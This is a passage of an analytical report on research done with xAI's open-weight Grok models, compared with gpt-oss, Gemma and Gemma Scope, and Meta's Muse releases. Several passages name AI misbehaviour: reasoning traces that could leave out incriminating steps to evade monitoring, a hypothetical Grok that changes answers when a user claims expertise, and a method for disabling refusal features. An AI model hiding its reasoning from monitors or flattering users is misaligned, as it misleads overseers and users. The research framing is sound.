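They started with the weights alone, before giving the models any text. They wrote out each of an expert's three matrices as one long list, which for Grok-1 has about 201 million numbers, and compared the lists of different experts in the same layer by cosine similarity:

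$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Mixtral's experts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4, while those of Grok-1 and DeepSeekMoE scored close to 0.

Two experts can score near zero and still produce identical outputs if they contain the same neurons in a different order. Each Grok-1 expert has 32,768 neurons, and each neuron consists of one row of *W_up*, one row of *W_gate* and one column of *W_down*. To allow for reordering, the study rearranged the neurons in several layers to find the closest match between experts. Grok-1's scores rose only to around 0.01, which is no sign of a hidden resemblance, since picking the best match for each neuron from 32,768 candidates would give scores of roughly 0.05 even if the weights were random.

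In Mixtral, the best match for a neuron in one expert was usually at or near the same position in the other, so the neurons hardly needed rearranging. That would be unlikely if the experts had developed separately, and it suggests that Mistral AI started them all as copies of one network.

Lo and colleagues then ran text through each model normally and saved every layer's output. Next, they fed each layer its saved input again with all the experts switched on and compared the experts' outputs. They did this for the phrase "As an open source alternative to" and for ten Wikipedia passages totaling about 1,100 tokens.

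Grok-1's eight experts gave very similar outputs for every token in a short phrase, even though their weights had almost nothing in common. Lo and colleagues suggest this is because the experts are so large that each may be able to learn a bit of everything.

Another possible explanation is that the outputs share one large component and differ in everything else. Suppose one expert outputs (10, 1, 0) and another outputs (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but without the first number it is zero. One of the study's results suggests this. When it averaged the neurons in each expert, the experts' *W_gate* matrices became much more alike. Averaging cancels out the differences between neurons and leaves what they have in common, so Grok-1's experts do seem to share something that the comparison of full matrices did not show.

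A researcher could test this by subtracting each expert's average output over many tokens and comparing what remains. If the experts are interchangeable, an engineer could shrink the model by deleting some of them, with little loss in performance. Deleting them would do much more damage if they share only a constant component.

### The router and the neurons

A router has one list of numbers for each expert and gives the expert a high score when the token's own list points in a similar direction. *W_gate* similarly determines which neurons respond inside the expert. Lo and colleagues therefore checked whether two experts with similar router lists also have similar *W_gate* matrices. They used R² (the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains) to compare the two sets of similarities across every pair of experts in a layer.

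| | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts the router can choose from | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Similarity of expert weights | 0.2 to 0.4 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Average R², router and *W_gate* | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Average R², router and *W_up* | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Average R², router and *W_down* | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Neurons with a gate value above 0.001 in size | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25.3% |
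| Do the chosen experts have the largest outputs? | Usually | Sometimes | No |

The link in Grok-1 is weaker than in the other two models, but it is probably real. Eight experts make only 28 pairs, and two unrelated sets of 28 numbers would have an average R² of about 1/27, or 0.04. Grok-1's R² is also 0.04 for *W_up* and *W_down*, so those two figures are no evidence of a link, but 0.15 is well above chance.

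In the early layers of Grok-1, experts with similar router lists mostly have similar gates, with a correlation of 0.89 in the first layer. After layer 25, the correlation tends to be negative, reaching −0.83 in layer 30, though it is still positive in nearly a third of these later layers, including the last three.

Lo and colleagues propose that the link arises because the router and the gates both select, and so learn similar knowledge. That fits Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, where the correlation is positive in nearly every layer. It doesn't explain why, in Grok-1's middle layers, experts with more similar router vectors tend to have less similar gates.

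In Mixtral, the two experts that the router picks are usually the ones with the largest outputs. Grok-1 showed no such pattern on the short phrase, and on the longer text its experts with larger outputs tended, if anything, to get lower scores from the router. The study's tentative explanation is that few of Grok-1's neurons are active. Another possible explanation is the normalization step after Grok-1's experts, which cancels differences in the overall size of their combined output. That step could also explain why the outputs barely grow from layer to layer in Grok-1 but become much larger in Mixtral.

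Grok-1's figure of 25.3% active neurons is partly due to its activation function. Grok-1 uses GELU, while the other two models use SiLU. For an input of −5, SiLU gives about −0.03, which the study counts as active, while GELU gives about −0.000001. A neuron with a value that close to zero contributes practically nothing, so the difference isn't just a matter of definition. Since Grok-1 also uses only two of its eight experts per token, only about 6% of the expert neurons in a layer are active for any one token. Skipping the rest might save computation.

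Grok-1's router spread the work fairly evenly among the experts on a prompt of about 64 tokens, with some high scores after layer 30. In the same test, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral routed tokens in nearly the same way as each other. If the same is true of Grok, the routing in the published base model would be a good guide to the routing in the chatbot, but nobody outside xAI can check this.

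### How far the results can be trusted

The findings about Grok-1's weights are solid because anyone can recompute them from the file, but the findings about its behaviour are based on very little text. Lo and colleagues repeated their tests of Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE on about 538,000 tokens of encyclopedia text, mathematics and code, and got the same results. They lacked the computing resources to include Grok-1, so its results on longer text still depend on about 1,100 tokens.

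The study also concludes that experts become more diverse if a developer trains the whole model from scratch than if it starts from copies of an existing network. Classing Grok-1 as trained from scratch depends on xAI's release post, which describes the model as "trained from scratch by xAI". The phrase could mean only that xAI didn't build on another company's model. It doesn't strictly rule out xAI training a smaller network first and copying it eight times.

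The near-zero similarities make copying unlikely, but using them to support xAI's statement would be circular, because the study uses that statement to explain them. The study also had no confirmed case of copying for comparison, since Mistral AI hasn't disclosed how it trained Mixtral. Better evidence comes from separate work on the Skywork-MoE model, which the study cites. The model's developers tracked experts during training and found that experts that began as copies stayed more alike than those that began with random weights.

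Lo and colleagues advised putting more experts in the deeper layers and fewer in the last one. Grok-1 had little influence on this advice, which was based on a pattern in Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. To test it, they trained six small models, five of which had an ordinary feed-forward network in place of the experts in one layer. The average benchmark score was 39.8 with experts in every layer, 39.4 with the ordinary network in layer 1, 38.0 with it in layer 18 and 38.9 with it in layer 24, the last. These differences are small but consistent with the advice.

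### An early benchmark

The week after xAI released Grok-1, engineers at the Vector Institute tested whether it was the best open model. They used three MMLU subjects and put five worked examples before each question. The table compares Grok-1 with the two strongest open models in their test. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Model | High school mathematics (270 questions) | College mathematics (100) | Global facts (100) | Total correct (470) |
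|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.5% | 46% | 51% | 201 |
| Grok-1 | 39.6% | 41% | 44% | 192 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.6% | 40% | 48% | 184 |

The Vector Institute called the results underwhelming for such a large model and concluded that Grok-1 fell short of the best open models. "Underwhelming" is fair, since Grok-1 is nearly seven times the size of Mixtral. But the conclusion that it fell short is too strong, because a gap of nine questions out of 470 could easily be chance. The test also can't confirm or refute the 73% that xAI reported for Grok-1, because that score covers all 57 subjects, many of which are easier for language models than mathematics.

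The engineers also measured toxicity. They had Grok-1 complete sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, then scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. Grok-1's average toxicity score was 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.378 for Mixtral, 0.255 for GPT-3.5 and 0.222 for GPT-4.

They speculated that xAI might have wanted this, since it had advertised Grok as having a rebellious streak. That seems unlikely, because the released checkpoint dates from before xAI gave the chatbot its personality, and Mixtral, which had no such marketing, scored slightly higher. Grok-1 probably differs from the GPT models because it had no post-training, a caveat the Vector Institute mentions. The scores are now mainly of historical interest.

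### Fine-tuning and compression

ModelScope's *Hands-on Training and Inference with Grok 300B* describes using LoRA to fine-tune Grok-1 to write a question in Chinese when given a passage and the answer. ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models, trained the model on about 10,000 examples averaging 305 tokens each. The run took about four hours on eight 80-gigabyte A100s.

The run used only 21 gigabytes of memory on each GPU because the software kept most of the model in the computer's main memory and moved pieces to the GPUs as needed. ModelScope noted that gaming cards with 24 gigabytes should therefore work in theory.

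In one of the two published sample results, Grok-1 reproduced the reference question exactly. In the other, the passage gave 6 to 12 weeks as the answer. Grok-1 generated a question about how many months into pregnancy symptoms begin, while the reference question was how long they take to begin. The run showed that an ordinary eight-GPU machine could fine-tune Grok-1, but two samples are too few to judge how well the training worked.

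The fine-tuning run also gives a rough estimate of how long the check missing from the study of Grok-1's experts would take. The run processed about three million tokens in four hours. At that speed, 538,000 tokens would take about 45 minutes, although recording every expert's output would add to this. A group with access to such a machine could probably complete the check in a day or two.

The rest of the work on Grok-1's weights is engineering, mainly AMD's 8-bit copy and the PyTorch version from HPC-AI Tech.

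### Papers that needed only the dimensions

Computer architects have used Grok-1 to test designs for new chips. *Duplex* (2024) proposes a processor that does some of its calculations next to the memory, and estimates the processor's speed by simulating Grok-1 and four other models. The simulation uses the number and size of each model's layers, but not its learned weights. It runs on artificial data and assigns tokens to experts at random with equal probability. One of the other four models is Google's GLaM, whose weights were never public.

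Researchers could use the real weights to test the assumption of equal probability. The fairly even routing in Grok-1 somewhat supports it, but that result comes from a single short prompt.

*RoMe* (2025) uses Grok-1 in a similar way, along with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 405B, to simulate a memory system that reads data in larger blocks. Grok-1 contrasts with DeepSeek-V3, which picks eight of 256 small experts and so makes different demands on memory. Both projects needed only Grok-1's dimensions, which xAI could have published without releasing the weights.

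*u-$\mu$P* (2024), a paper on training methods, cites the Grok-1 repository. It extends muP, a family of methods that might explain the fixed multipliers in both Grok models. That explanation is more plausible because the original muP papers' authors include two of xAI's co-founders, Greg Yang and Igor Babuschkin.

Some papers cite Grok-1 without using it. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) repeats xAI's benchmark scores, mistakenly says that OpenAI released the model, and lists it as impossible to fine-tune. Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of how much research the release made possible.

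### Papers that queried a newer Grok

Researchers who want to know how Grok behaves usually pay to use the current version. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested what five models knew about threatened species. The researchers queried Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 through interfaces, and ran Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) on their own hardware. They chose these two open models over Grok-1, which had been available for well over a year. The absence of Grok-2.5 is unsurprising, since xAI released it in August 2025, the same month the tests took place.

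*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) followed the same pattern after Grok-2.5 was released. It accessed Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and ran a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on four H100s. The Qwen model is nearly as large as Grok-2.5, so size alone wouldn't have ruled Grok-2.5 out. However, unlike the released version of Grok-2.5, the Qwen model can also read images.

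Neither study tells us anything about the value of the open releases. Both would have been possible if xAI had never published any weights.

### Whether the work needed a former flagship

| Work | What it used | Could another model have replaced Grok? |
|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Grok-1 weights | Yes, another large mixture of experts |
| Vector Institute | Grok-1 weights | No, the aim was to test Grok-1 |
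| ModelScope | Grok-1 weights | Yes |
| AMD's 8-bit copy | Grok-1 weights | Yes |
| *Duplex* and *RoMe* | Grok-1 dimensions | Yes |
| Raschka | Grok-2.5 configuration | No, the interest was in a production model's design |

The study of Grok-1's experts benefited from the model's unusual features. Grok-1 was much larger than the other two models and used a different activation function, and few open mixture-of-experts models of its size existed at the time. Lo and colleagues chose it for these technical differences, its popularity and its performance, not because it had been behind a public chatbot.

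Only two entries use Grok because it was xAI's flagship or because Grok itself was of interest, and neither examines the model's internal workings. None of the work uses a released Grok model to explain anything about a closed Grok model.

### Why Grok-2.5 has attracted so little research

A short search of arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, found no paper that reported running Grok-2.5's weights. The queries covered experiments on the open model and interpretability and safety studies, in a few different wordings. The search could easily have missed a paper that mentions the model only in a table, so such work may exist but is probably rare. The most substantial published analysis of Grok-2.5 seems to be Raschka's reading of its architecture, which involved no experiments.

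Low use is normal for an open model. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of all downloads, and that 52 models were the starting point for 80% of the fine-tuned versions. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, obtained detailed download histories for six leading developers, and xAI was not among them. But those histories end in July 2025, before Grok-2.5 came out.

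The model was not an exception, even though it came from such a famous company. The obvious reason is cost, since even a small study means renting an eight-GPU machine or using a heavily compressed copy.

But some groups with hardware that could run Grok have chosen other models. *Semantic Parallelism* (2025) tested a way of placing experts and requests on GPUs, using a server with eight GPUs and a total of 768 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for either Grok model at 16-bit precision. The tests used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with 128 experts per layer and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 64. A method for distributing experts across GPUs is more useful, and easier to test, when there are many of them, so Grok, with only eight per layer, would have been a poor choice even on hardware that could run it.

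The licence probably matters less than cost, because Grok-1 has a standard open-source licence and has not attracted much research either.

A model's age matters more for some kinds of research than for others. Someone who wants to know what Grok tells its users today has little reason to test a 2024 model. But an old model can stay popular for years in research on methods. *MoEless* (2026), which presents a system for running mixture-of-experts models more cheaply, still uses Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, alongside Phi-3.5-MoE and Llama 4 Scout. Mixtral is older than both Grok releases but about a sixth of the size of Grok-2.5.

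*Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that the Grok-1 release would have been more responsible and significantly more influential if xAI had added a system card, research on the model's failures and guidance for people building on it. Better documentation would certainly have helped safety researchers. But researchers used Mixtral even though its developers also kept their training method secret. Documentation seems to matter less when a model is cheap to run and works with standard tools.

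The best explanation is probably that researchers can answer most of the same questions more easily with other open models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of 13 open mixture-of-experts models, including gpt-oss and several from Qwen and DeepSeek, but none of the Grok models. They measured what share of a model's neurons contributed strongly to its answers on a set of tasks. Within the Qwen and DeepSeek families, newer models scored better while using a smaller share.

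They then studied checkpoints saved at different points in the training of OLMoE, a fully open model. The share of neurons in use rose at first and later fell, even as the model kept improving. The Grok releases could not have supported either analysis, because they include no intermediate checkpoints and no two properly comparable models.

In the models with shared experts, Ying and colleagues found that the ten experts most often important to the answers were all shared, and they suggest that responsibility becomes concentrated there during training. Grok-2.5 has an unusually large dense branch, so it would be a good test of whether routed experts contribute less when the shared component is bigger. Researchers could switch off the dense branch or the experts in one layer at a time and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This would require a single eight-GPU machine and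 no further training.

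## Former flagships and small siblings compared, question by question

Some researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma over Grok. Models from either family can run on a single GPU, and both families have looser licences than Grok-2.5 and much fuller documentation than either Grok model. These small siblings are the better choice for several research questions, but they are little help for finding out what a particular flagship memorised.

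### gpt-oss and Gemma as research material

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Google's Gemma 4, from 2026, comes in five sizes. The table compares the two largest with gpt-oss and Grok-2.5.

| Model | Stored parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Memory for weights as released (gigabytes) | Versions published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 3.6 | 14 | Post-trained |
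| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 | 5.1 | 65 | Post-trained |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 | 3.8 | 52 | Base and post-trained |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 31 | 64 | Base and post-trained |
| Grok-2.5 | 269.5 | 115 | 539 | Post-trained |

The larger gpt-oss model fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU because OpenAI stores its experts at 4.25 bits per parameter. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company post-trained the models in this format, so the published weights are the ones it tested. Grok-1's 8-bit file, by contrast, is probably a copy that xAI rounded after training.

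OpenAI also discloses more about training in the card than xAI has for either Grok model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs, which would cost about $8.2 million at the November 2026 median rental price of $3.92 an hour. OpenAI trained the models on trillions of tokens of text, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. It reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially about biological weapons. To teach the models to refuse dangerous requests, it used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training data or the base models.

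OpenAI seems not to have replaced gpt-oss. In August 2026, it was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its own chip, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

Gemma 4 has the advantage of coming in matching base and post-trained versions. Google DeepMind also supplies compressed copies, and the 31-billion-parameter model's takes 19 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model is strong for its size. On Arena, where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, it scored 1,451 in June 2026, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 1,508. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Gemma's answer to Claude's about 42% of the time.

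Both families use the Apache 2.0 licence, to which OpenAI adds a usage policy. The Apache licence lets a group distil the models or train other models on their outputs, which xAI's licence for Grok-2.5 restricts.

### Gemma Scope

Google's other advantage is Gemma Scope, its collection of ready-made sparse autoencoders. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the calculation that turns activations into features, the entries in an autoencoder's longer list, as

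$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *M* and *b* are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A second matrix turns the features *c* back into an approximation of *x*. Training favours a close match that uses few features.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 base models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The release was meant to help researchers outside industry, few of whom could afford to train a full set. The autoencoders use a version of ReLU that sets small positive numbers to zero as well as negative ones. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.2, 1.3 and −0.4 become 0, 1.3 and 0.

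The second set covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer has 12 autoencoders, one for each combination of three points in the layer, two feature counts (about 16,000 or 262,000) and two levels of sparsity. The set also includes transcoders, which approximate a layer's feed-forward network using sparse features and help researchers trace how one feature leads to another.

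According to an automatic summary on the site Endigest, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the second set and trained over a trillion parameters in total. A similar set for Grok-2.5, with one 262,144-feature autoencoder at each of three points in all 64 layers, would have about 825 billion parameters in total, three times as many as Grok-2.5 itself.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope to examine whether sparse autoencoders are necessary. Each neuron in an ordinary feed-forward network has a key, the pattern it responds to, and a value, which it adds to the token's list of numbers when it responds. The study compared these neurons with Gemma Scope's features for Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, and with other groups' autoencoders for other models. The Gemma autoencoders had about 100 features active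 at a time. The neurons were nearly as easy to interpret as the autoencoders' features.

The study also used Gemma Scope's transcoders, but only for the 2-billion-parameter model, because the researchers knew of no public ones for the other models. In the first 11 layers, those transcoders had on average between 70 and 115 active features out of about 16,000.

This result is encouraging for anyone studying Grok, since every open-weight model includes feed-forward units that are already trained. But the study used small models, and Grok-1's experts contain 16.8 million neurons, so a researcher would need to automate most of the labelling.

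Gemma Scope has other limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, discusses several known faults of sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given basic research on them a lower priority. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation describes tools for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and appears to offer none for Gemma 4, so anyone who wants the full set has to work on an older model.

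### Meta's former flagship and its small sibling

Meta has opened a much more recent former flagship than Grok-1 or Grok-2.5. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August 2026 and promised five days later to publish the weights (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). By late August, Meta's website listed a newer version (Meta, *Muse Spark 1.3*). Meta released the weights of version 1.2 on 15 October, about 71 days after its launch (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

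Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion per token. It stores three times as many parameters as Grok-2.5 but activates little more than a third as many. It also came with much better software. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for fast text generation, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, all available on the day of release. Retired models can therefore be released with good tooling, and the poor tooling around Grok was xAI's choice.

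Muse Glimmer, the small sibling that Meta released in August, has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta made it by distillation, and Verdict reports that the first stage used "logit distillation", which trains a student model to match its teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. The usual loss is

$$L = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

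where *p(v)* is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *q(v)* is the student's. If the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.085. It falls to zero when the two sets match. Ordinary pretraining only tells the student which word actually came next.

This method makes the outputs similar without directly constraining the internals. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* describes Glimmer as a dense model with a design like Gemma's. It has no experts or router, so researchers can't use it to learn how the larger model's routing works.

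Because both models are open, researchers can measure how well a small sibling stands in for a flagship. They could repeat the sentence-deletion test that Chlenski and colleagues used. This would address what Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem, one of the open problems they list for the field.

The result would matter for other developers too. Meta trained Glimmer directly on its flagship's probabilities, while OpenAI reports only that it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for its closed models. If Glimmer turned out to be a poor guide to Muse Spark, it would be hard to trust gpt-oss as a guide to o3. However, Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) doesn't specify which version of Muse Spark was the teacher. Glimmer came out five days after version 1.2, so Meta may have used an earlier version.

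### Five research questions

The table rates former flagships and small siblings on five questions. The last column adds flagships that were open from launch, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.

| Question | Former flagship | Small sibling | Flagship open from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does routing work at production scale? | Fair: the Grok models are large but have only eight experts per layer. Muse Spark Open is a better choice | Fair: gpt-oss has 128 experts per layer but fits on one GPU | Best: Kimi K3 is very large and has 896 experts |
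| Does a safety-training method leave detectable traces? | Poor: xAI published neither its method nor a before-and-after pair | Best: Gemma has pairs with tools for both halves, and OpenAI names its method | Fair: the methods are current, but the largest models are expensive to examine |
| How do reasoning traces relate to internal computation? | Poor for Grok: both models predate xAI's reasoning models | Best: gpt-oss shows its full reasoning, which OpenAI did not train directly | Good: DeepSeek V4 reasons at full scale, but recording its activations costs more |
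| What had a deployed product memorised? | Best: the weights are the product's own, or close to them | Poor: the size differs, and the training data may too | Best, but only for that developer's own product |
| How did a developer's models change over time? | Poor so far: xAI has published one base model and one assistant | Good: Gemma has several comparable generations, though none is Google's flagship | Best: DeepSeek has published successive flagships |

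### Routing at production scale

The number of experts affects how evenly a router can spread tokens among them. If a server processed 1,000 tokens at once and the router picked experts at random, each Grok expert would receive 250 tokens on average, with a typical variation of 5.5%. Each gpt-oss expert would receive 31, with a variation of 17.6%, and each Kimi K3 expert 18, with a variation of 23.5%. Real routers do not choose at random, but a method for balancing many small experts would be easier to develop on gpt-oss than on Grok.

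All of gpt-oss's experts fit on one GPU, which is a weakness here. In a large service, experts sit on many GPUs, and the delay in sending tokens between them affects performance. A researcher can split gpt-oss across several machines, but its experts are so small that the timings would not be realistic. Muse Spark Open is large enough that this delay arises naturally. None of the releases includes a record of real users' requests, so researchers have to supply their own.

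gpt-oss has already been useful for studying how routing works inside a model. Ying and colleagues counted an expert as key to a task if it contributed strongly to at least 60% of the task's questions. Of all the models they studied, gpt-oss had the highest proportion of key experts but used unusually few of its neurons. Unlike the models with shared experts, it spread the work across many experts.

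They then suggest that low neuron use may explain why GPT-5 performs so well in practice. They had no access to GPT-5's neurons, so they are guessing about a closed flagship from its small sibling. The guess could be right, but GPT-5 might use its neurons quite differently from the smaller model.

### Traces of safety training

Gemma 3 is the most convenient model for comparing base and chat versions because Gemma Scope 2 has autoencoders for the base version and copies of them adjusted for the chat version. A feature in one therefore has a natural counterpart in the other.

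A group could give both versions 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones, look for features that respond to the dangerous requests much more strongly in the chat version, and then switch those features off. If the chat version stopped refusing, the features would be part of how it refuses. The group would need a second set of requests to confirm the features it found, because a search through 262,144 features at the 1% significance level would turn up about 2,600 by chance.

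Even this would not isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat version also learned to follow instructions, write code and hold a conversation. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two copies of the base model on data that differs only in its safety examples. On a related question, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses Gemma Scope 2 to examine what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

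gpt-oss has no base version, but it is useful for a different reason. OpenAI has stated that it used deliberative alignment, so a group that thinks it has found the signature of that method can check whether the signature appears in gpt-oss and is absent from models trained in other ways. With Grok-2.5, nobody outside xAI could tell whether a detector had given the right answer, because xAI hasn't described its safety training.

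### Reasoning traces and internal computation

Safety researchers want to know whether the steps a reasoning model writes out before answering are how it actually reaches the answer.

gpt-oss suits this question well. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that the company put no direct supervision on the models' reasoning. If it had rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the models might have learned to leave incriminating steps out. In one published example, OpenAI told gpt-oss-120b never to use the number 5. The model kept it out of its answers but used it freely in its reasoning.

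Users can also set reasoning to low, medium or high. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% without tools at the three settings. The weights are the same at every setting, so a researcher can study problems that the model solves only when it reasons for longer.

A researcher could train a simple classifier to predict the model's final answer from its activations just before the reasoning starts. If the classifier were right 80% of the time on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, the model's answer would often be set before it wrote any steps. The researcher could then change a step halfway through the reasoning and see whether the answer changed.

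These experiments produce a lot of data. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b uses over 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem on average. Saving one activation vector per layer for each of 20,000 tokens takes about 2.8 gigabytes for gpt-oss-20b and 21 gigabytes for Grok-2.5. Gemma 4 also has a reasoning mode and would be a good second model for checking whether a result is specific to OpenAI's model.

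### What a deployed product had memorised

To test for memorisation, a researcher gives a model the beginning of a known text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. With the weights, the researcher can calculate the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce the passage.

If each of the next 50 tokens has a probability of 0.98, the model will write the whole passage about 36% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about 0.5% of the time, or once in 200 attempts. Someone using a paid interface could easily miss such a passage, though it may matter a great deal to its author or to a person whose private details it contains.

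This question is about one particular model, so a former flagship is the right material. Grok-2.5 answered real users in 2024, so the product could have reproduced any passage that its weights can reproduce, unless a filter stopped it. Grok-1 is less direct evidence because it is the base model, and fine-tuning could have made the chatbot more or less likely to recite memorised text.

Researchers can't apply results from Gemma to Gemini in this way. Google DeepMind filtered Gemma 4's training data to reduce the risk of recitation, and the models are probably much smaller than Gemini. Gemini may therefore be able to complete a passage that Gemma 4 can't. Researchers face the same problem if they use gpt-oss to draw conclusions about the models in ChatGPT.

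It is harder to test whether a model has memorised a passage without its training data, because the model may also assign a high probability to a predictable passage it has never seen, such as a standard legal notice. Researchers can compare each passage with similar text written after the model's training ended, which the model can't have memorised.

### Change over time

Studying how models change requires at least two that are otherwise comparable. xAI's two releases are not, because Grok-1 is a base model and Grok-2.5 is an assistant. Grok-2.5 would be considerably more useful if xAI also released Grok 3 as an assistant.

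Gemma has the best-documented history of the small siblings. From Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) to Gemma 4 (31 billion), the Arena score rose from 1,366 to 1,451 and the 2026 AIME score from 20.8% to 89.2%. The AIME gain exaggerates how much the underlying model improved, because only Gemma 4 reasons before answering. Both generations include base versions, so a researcher could compare those to exclude the effects of post-training. But this would only show how Google's small models developed, and Google may have developed Gemini differently.

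Successive flagship releases let researchers study how a model changes between versions. Ying and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V2 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a later version with more emphasis on programming. The share of neurons that contributed strongly rose from 4.9% to 6.3% on one coding test and from 2.7% to 3.3% on another, although the newer model used a smaller share across all the tests combined. They suggest that a model uses more neurons while it is acquiring a skill and fewer once it has mastered it, but outside researchers cannot check whether the same happened between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

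### What flagships open from launch leave for the others

Flagships that were open from launch do well on all five questions. They are as large as former flagships and use methods as recent as those in the small siblings. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion and uses 40 billion. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, while Grok-2.5 is about two years old.

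The main argument against studying current open models is their cost. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take 1.4 terabytes and would need 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But the smaller version of DeepSeek V4 is about the size of Grok-2.5 and would fit on two such GPUs at the same precision, so a group that can afford to study Grok-2.5 can also afford a current model with a more typical design.

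The Grok models' one remaining advantage is that the closed models xAI sells now descend from them. People who study a particular developer can reply that this connection is exactly what they need. If a journalist has evidence that Grok gave slanted answers about the 2024 US election, for example, they may want to know whether the slant came from the model or from the instructions and search results that xAI added. Running Grok-2.5 without those additions would help answer that in a way that studying Kimi K3 could not, as long as the released file matches the version that gave the answers.

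The reply is strongest when the study is about the old product itself. For example, a regulator can investigate what Grok had memorised in 2024 without assuming anything about later models. Using Grok-2.5 to explain Grok 4.7 does require such assumptions, and the value of that study depends on how much xAI kept from one generation to the next.

Most closed flagships have no comparable open predecessor. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. Someone studying OpenAI's recent models has to use gpt-oss as a substitute, which is related to the closed models but isn't an earlier version of them. For questions about training methods, gpt-oss may be good enough, and even better than an old flagship, because OpenAI trained it with methods similar to those it used for its recent closed models.

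Researchers can also learn more from a former flagship by using open flagships as controls. Suppose a researcher finds that Grok-2.5 changes its answer when a user claims to be an expert. If Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 do the same, the behavior is probably common to language models, and Grok-2.5's link to later Grok models adds no information. If only Grok-2.5 does it, the behavior may come from xAI's training, and the researcher can use Grok 4.7's paid interface to test the prediction that it does the same.

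## How much the released models reveal about their successors

Suppose a researcher finds that Grok-2.5 changes its answer when a user claims to be an expert, and concludes that Grok 4.7 does the same. The conclusion relies on four premises:

1. The file that xAI published is the model that people used.
2. xAI kept the relevant part of the design or training in the later model.
3. The finding depends on the part that xAI kept.
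4. Nothing that xAI changed later overrides it.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four hold with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. The conclusion is more likely than that, because Grok 4.7 could behave the same way for unrelated reasons. Roughly,

$$P = c + (1-c)\,b$$

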